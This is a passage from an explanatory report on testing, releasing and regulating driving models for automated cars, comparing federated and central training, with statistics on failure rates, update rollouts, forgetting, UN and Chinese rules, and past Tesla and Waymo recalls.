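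CARLA requires entrants to reach a minimum Driving Score in a qualifying test to enter the main competition. A single minimum score isn't enough for a car on public roads, since good merging could make up for bad braking. The developer should set separate minimums for emergency braking, for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, and for conditions such as snow and night, where earlier tests found large differences. It should set them before seeing the results, or it may be tempted to lower a minimum that the new version narrowly misses.

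The new version should also drive the same routes as the current one. Suppose it passes 20 routes that the current version fails and fails 12 that the current version passes. It passes eight more routes overall, but if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Engineers should examine the 12 new failures regardless of the total, particularly if several involve the same hazard.

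### How much a clean result proves

A model that passes every test can still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails on a share p of routes, its chance of passing n independent routes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the rule of three, an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

With no failures in 220 routes, a failure rate as high as about 1.4% is still possible. For the 60 emergency-braking routes, the limit is 5%. For a single situation with five routes, where the approximation no longer works, the exact limit is 45%. To show that a model fails on fewer than one route in 10,000, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 different routes without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to routes like those in the test.

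Federated training makes this harder because every round produces another candidate. A version with a true failure rate of 1.4% has about a 5% chance of passing all 220 routes. If a developer tested 20 such versions and their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 64%. Successive versions resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but the developer should still reserve some routes for the version it intends to release.

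### Who holds the test data

Simulated routes contain no customers' recordings, so the server can run them without affecting anyone's privacy. Tests on real images are harder to arrange. A carmaker can record a central test set with its own vehicles and label it, as it would the data for training the student model in FedE2E. It must keep the test set separate from the training data, because a model can do well on scenes it has trained on and fail on new ones. The test set will lack hazards that only customers' cars have met.

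In a federation of companies, each member can keep a labelled test set, run the combined model on it and report the results by condition. The members would have to agree on labelling rules and on what counts as a failure. They would also have to trust each other's figures, though an independent auditor could check them on site.

Cars can also test a model locally. Each car could compare the model's proposed path with the one its driver took, and report only the number of cases and large errors in each driving condition. Secure aggregation could add up these counts across the fleet without revealing any one car's. This works for steering and path prediction, where the driver's actions provide the reference answer. It can't count missed pedestrians in unlabelled images, and engineers can't view the recordings behind a high error count.

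Roadside recordings are another source of test scenes. *DriveE2E* (2025) takes traffic that sensors recorded at real intersections and rebuilds it as closed-loop scenes in the CARLA simulator. An independent body could hold such scenes and give every manufacturer the same test. The scenes would represent real traffic better than invented situations do, but only at places with sensors, and someone would still have to protect the original recordings.

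### Silent trials in cars

After simulator tests, a new model can run in real cars without controlling them, which is often called shadow mode. It receives live camera images while the driver or the current model drives. The car records where the new model would have acted differently, for example by not braking when the driver braked hard. This tests the model with real cameras, dirt and weather at little risk, as long as the car's computer can run both models without slowing the one in control.

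By the rule of three, showing that a serious failure happens less than once in a million kilometres takes three million kilometres without one. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 30 kilometres a day, covers that distance in ten days. But the trial would have to detect every failure, and a disagreement between the new model and the driver may be the driver's mistake. If both miss a cyclist, the car records no disagreement.

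Software can find some of these misses. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model and flags images in which the detector has probably missed a person. On everyday photographs, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 64.3% of people overall and 84.5% of those in images the monitor accepted. The monitor needs a second large network, which a car might have to run later, while parked.

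A silent trial is still an open-loop test, because the new model's steering commands don't move the car. If the model would have drifted a metre to the left, the car stays in its lane and the next image looks normal. Engineers can rebuild the scenes of the most worrying disagreements in a simulator and let the model drive through them, but they need details of each scene. A carmaker that keeps all recordings in its customers' cars has to recreate the scene with a test vehicle or ask the owner for that one clip.

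## Releasing updates and keeping the whole fleet current

A model that passes its tests makes driving safer only in the cars that install it. The developer has to get the same file into every car, monitor how the cars drive with it, and be able to withdraw it. Most of this work is the same for centralized and federated training, because either way the car receives a finished file of weights.

### Delivering a model and withdrawing it

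The developer first signs the model file. The developer's software computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and combines it with a secret key to make a signature. The car computes the hash of the downloaded file, checks the signature with a matching public key, and rejects the file if the check fails. A valid signature shows that the file came from the developer unchanged, but a model spoiled by poisoned training updates would also pass.

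The new version then goes to a small group of cars. If 10,000 cars each drive 30 kilometres a day for a week without a serious failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about one per 700,000 kilometres. A week in July provides no evidence about driving in snow, so the developer has to watch the version closely again in winter.

Cars usually install an update while parked. In a common design, the car stores the new version beside the old one and switches over when it restarts, so it can switch back if the new version doesn't start properly. UN Regulation No. 156 (2021), which covers software updates, requires that cars be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted over-the-air update. A car may begin installing only if it has enough power to finish and, if necessary, to recover. The manufacturer must also be able to tell the user beforehand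 what the update changes, and afterwards whether it succeeded.

The rule on restoring the previous version covers failed installations. It doesn't apply when a model installs correctly but makes the car brake late for cyclists. In that case, the manufacturer itself has to notice the problem and send out the earlier version, or a corrected one, as another update.

With federated learning, the manufacturer has to repair the shared model on the server as well as the copies in the cars. Suppose engineers find a fault in version 500, which the cars are running, after the server has reached version 520. Restoring the old version in the cars leaves the fault in training, because the last 20 rounds all built on version 500. The manufacturer has to return the server to a stored copy of the last sound version and discard everything after it. If secure aggregation hid the individual updates, engineers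 can't subtract the harmful one. They also have no recordings to show which scenes caused the fault.

### How long old versions stay on the road

If 5% of a million cars lack an update after 30 days, 50,000 still run the old model. If each drives 30 kilometres a day, together they drive 1.5 million kilometres a day on that model. Their deployed-model age keeps growing until they install the update.

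A fleet-wide figure can hide a region that is far behind. Suppose 60,000 of the million cars are in a mountain district and half of them lack the update. Those 30,000 cars make up most of the fleet's 50,000 outdated cars, while nearly 98% of cars elsewhere are current. Poor coverage can delay both a car's training updates and its downloads, so the cars with the least influence on a new model may be the last to receive it.

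Manufacturers publish little about how quickly owners install over-the-air updates. The best public figures cover recalls of every kind. *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives an average completion rate of 62.1% for major manufacturers' recalls issued from 2018 to 2022. That rate is from the fifth quarterly report after a remedy became available, or roughly 15 months. Many of these recalls required a visit to a workshop, so wireless updates can probably achieve a higher rate. NHTSA can't verify the numbers that manufacturers supply.

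Wireless updates can be much faster. Tesla told the regulator in October 2021 that over 99.8% of 11,704 recalled cars had installed an urgent fix within about a week. Their owners had signed up to try unfinished software, so they were probably quicker than most to install it. Waymo, which owns its robotaxis and doesn't need anyone's consent to update them, took from 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 to update its fleet after two of its cars hit the same towed truck. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that NHTSA officials are seeing more recalls that manufacturers can fix over the air.

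During any rollout, cars on the road run different versions of the driving model. If the developer chose the first cars to update at random, it can monitor the update by comparing old and new versions on similar roads in the same week. Running mixed versions also affects the data collected for later training. If cars save the scenes their own model is uncertain about, an outdated car will keep saving scenes that the newest model already handles well.

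### A hypothetical new road sign

Suppose a city puts up a new sign that gives cyclists priority at certain junctions. The following timeline shows where central and federated training differ, using invented durations in days. It assumes that the federated fleet completes one round per night and needs 20 rounds.

| Step | Central | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Cars record enough examples | 14 | 14 |
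| Cars upload the clips | 5 | 0 |
| Labelling | 4 | 14 |
| Training | 3 | 20 |
| Validation and any approval | 30 | 30 |
| Release to 95% of cars | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 86 | 108 |

Keeping the clips in the cars saves five days of uploading, but labelling takes longer because annotators can't see the clips. The developer first has to photograph the sign with its own test cars, train a model to label it and send that model to the fleet. The 20 nights of training include sending the model updates. Overall, the federated version arrives 22 days later.

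Validation and installation take 60 days in both cases, more than half of either total. A developer that halved that time would save 30 days, more than it would save by switching from federated to central training. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the two methods would tie if federated labelling took only four days and training only eight rounds.

Deployed-model age doesn't show this difference. When the release reaches 95% of cars, the model is 60 days old under both methods, because its age is counted from the end of training, which is day 26 in the central case and day 48 in the federated one. By then, the sign has been standing for 86 and 108 days, respectively. A developer should therefore also record when the newest training data were collected and how long a known change on the road has gone without a fix.

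### Changing roads and forgotten winters

Measurements of how quickly a driving model ages are hard to find. The day, night and snow tests described earlier compare conditions, so they give little evidence of how a model trained this year would perform next year. A direct test would keep one model unchanged, retrain a second on recent data, and compare them on newly labeled images recorded along the same routes every month. If both models score lower in January, winter images are harder, but if only the unchanged model scores lower, its age is the likely cause.

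Retraining on recent data can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current data, even if this changes weights that mattered for data no longer present. In the earlier one-weight example, the error is lowest at a weight of 0.4 for snowy data and 1.2 for ordinary data. If no car sees snow for several months, training moves the weight to 1.2, and in December the error on snow is back to 1.92.

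Forgetting differs from client drift, in which cars pull the model in different directions during the same round. Even perfect averaging can't prevent forgetting if every car has only summer images. A developer who trains centrally can mix last winter's recordings into each training run, but in federated learning a car with limited storage may have deleted them, and the server never had them. AI Sweden's project with Zenseact on learning from data streams lists forgetting and drifting data among the problems it still has to solve.

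Kou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FedEMA*, try to reduce forgetting by having the server keep part of the previous model. After each round it computes

w_new = β · w_old + (1 − β) · w_avg

where w_old is the model it sent out last time, w_avg is the ordinary federated average and β = 2/(N + 1). N is called the window size. In one set of tests it was 5, so the server kept a third of the old model. Each car also adds a term to its training error that depends on how confident its predictions are, which is meant to stop it from fitting temporary patterns too closely.

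In the one-weight example, suppose the shared value is 0.4 after winter and every car returns 1.2 in each summer round. Ordinary averaging would move the shared value to 1.2 at once. With β at one third, it reaches 0.93 after one round, 1.11 after two and 1.17 after three, because mixing in the old model is the same as taking two-thirds of the step that ordinary averaging would take each round. This slows forgetting for only a few rounds, and a summer could contain a hundred rounds.

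Kou and colleagues tested the method on two street-image datasets, each with two networks that assign a class to every pixel. The scores are mean intersection over union, which measures how well predicted and true areas overlap, averaged over the classes. The best possible score is 100. FedProx was the strongest competitor in all four tests.

| Network | Images | FedEMA | FedProx |
|---|---|---|---|
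| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 60.62 | 56.59 |
| DeepLabv3+ | CamVid | 74.73 | 74.60 |
| TopFormer | Cityscapes | 25.93 | 25.73 |
| TopFormer | CamVid | 41.79 | 42.10 |

The headline gain of 7.12% is the relative difference in the first row, where the scores differ by about four points. The other three differences are at most 0.31 points, about the size of the variation the paper reports for each score. The comparison leaves out plain federated averaging, so it doesn't show how much the mixing step adds.

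These scores also don't measure forgetting. To measure it, Kou and colleagues would have had to train on one set of conditions, continue on another and then test again on the first. Two details in the formulas make the gain harder to interpret. Smaller windows gave better results, but in the printed formula a smaller window keeps more of the old model, although the word suggests it would keep less. The paper also gives the confidence term opposite signs in different places, and one version would reward the overconfident predictions that the term is supposed to prevent.

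A separate minimum score for snow in the release test would catch a model that had become worse at winter driving after training on summer data, but it wouldn't restore the lost performance. To restore it, the server could also train the model after each round on stored winter recordings from the developer's test vehicles, excluding any used for testing.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

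The copy of the model that drives the car normally does not change until the manufacturer has tested and released a new version. In the example, validation and installation delay the update by 60 days.

A car could instead drive with the model it trained overnight. It might then recognise a new road sign within days, but nobody would have tested the model. A car that spent August on dry motorways could start the winter worse at detecting snow than when it left the factory.

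Continuous learning also fits badly with how regulators identify software. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to record every software version in an approved system, and to keep data, such as a hash, for checking that nobody has altered the software. A model that changed overnight would match no version on record, and an inspector couldn't tell from the hash whether the car had learned something useful or an attacker had replaced its model.

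Manufacturers could let cars make small adjustments within tested limits, such as correcting for a slightly misaligned camera. They would have to test the extremes of the permitted range and prevent the car from exceeding them. This is feasible for a camera angle, which takes only a few numbers to describe, but not for the possible combinations of millions of weights.

### What the rules require when a model changes

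Regulation 156 defines software as digital data and instructions, so new weights count as a software update even if the program that runs them stays the same. Before each release, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects any approved system and whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle. It must also record the update's purpose, its target vehicles and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. When a manufacturer modifies an approved vehicle type, the authority can decide that the existing approval still holds or ask for a further test report.

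The required records don't include where the training data came from, so a federated model needs much the same paperwork as a centrally trained one. The authority also approves the manufacturer's update process as a whole and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The certificate shows that the manufacturer has a sound procedure for releasing models, but not that a particular model drives safely.

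A companion rule from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires manufacturers to manage the risk of cyber attacks on their vehicles, including risks from suppliers. A federated fleet sends files in both directions, so a manufacturer's risk assessment should cover both poisoned updates sent from cars to the server and forged models sent to the cars.

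*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, lists when the two regulations took effect in the EU. For ordinary mass-produced vehicles, Regulation 155 has applied to new types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. Regulation 156 applied from July 2022 to new types whose manufacturers use software to change approved features after registration, and from July 2024 to all new types. Since July 2026 it has also applied to every new complete vehicle that receives such changes. In Great Britain, both regulations became mandatory for new types on 1 June 2026, according to the agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

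Further rules depend on how much of the driving the car does. For systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has been in force since September 2024 and includes sections on monitoring and software identification. For cars that drive themselves in the EU, the rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last amended in March 2026. Its original text covers vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. Under the regulation, the approved driving software has an identification number, and manufacturers must report how safely the system performs in service. The system must not pose more risk than a human-driven vehicle in comparable situations.

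UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN vehicle forum had adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. The UN (2026) formally notified member countries on 30 July, under the provisional number 185. The regulation enters into force six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of those countries object. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026, and in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* a UN official gave January 2027 as the expected date. Countries that apply it will accept each other's approvals.

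The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement but voted for a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which needs national legislation to take effect. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. When the model changes, the manufacturer has to check whether the argument still holds. This approach suits learned models, which no short list of tests can cover, but it depends heavily on monitoring.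 A follow-up working group will discuss monitoring and reporting at its first meeting, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for 7 to 11 December 2026.

China controls updates more directly. Since 2022, manufacturers have had to file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry. Updates to automated driving functions at Level 3 or above, where the car drives itself under certain conditions, also need the ministry's approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened supervision and told manufacturers to test software thoroughly before releasing it. An update that removes a safety defect counts as a recall. A mandatory national standard for software updates, GB 44496-2024, took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026. Manufacturers that used federated training to release small updates frequently would have to make many filings under these rules.

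Two international standards cover in more detail how a model can fail, although neither is law in itself. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures, both before and after release. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies safety engineering to AI in road vehicles, from the choice of training data to monitoring on the road. Under both standards, developers need to review the evidence again for each new model.

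A federated developer has particular difficulty providing evidence about its training data. It can collect counts of scenes from the cars by weather, place and object type, but it can't open the images to check the counts.

### Recalls and crashes after updates

No known crash, recall or investigation involves a fault traced to federated training. This is weak evidence of safety, because few federated models are known to run in customers' cars. Several cases from conventional systems show how updates go wrong.

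Tesla issued a recall in October 2021 after a new test version of its driving software proved able to interrupt communication between two chips in the car. When that happened, the vision networks received their data irregularly and misjudged other vehicles' speeds, which led to false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla withdrew the version within a day or so and sent out a correction. It knew of no crashes or injuries. An ordinary software fault had caused what looked like a perception error, so better training data wouldn't have fixed it, and a test on recorded images might have missed it.

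In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an unusual angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Both robotaxis used the same model, so they made the same mistake, and there was no time to learn from the first collision and prevent the second. Waymo began sending out a fix nine days later, finished after another 23 days and recalled the earlier software on 444 vehicles.

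An installed update may also not fully fix the problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen checks that drivers were paying attention while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024, partly because of crashes in cars that already had the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so a count of updated cars would have included any cars with that part switched off.

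To find out whether a late update contributed to a crash, investigators would need to know which version the car was running, which version was available and when the manufacturer had offered it. They could then rebuild the scene in a simulator and run both versions through it. If only the newer one brakes in time, the delay in installation probably mattered. If both fail, investigators have to examine how the model was trained. For a federated model, they have to work from logs of training rounds and participants, because the recordings stayed in cars that their owners may since have sold or scrapped.
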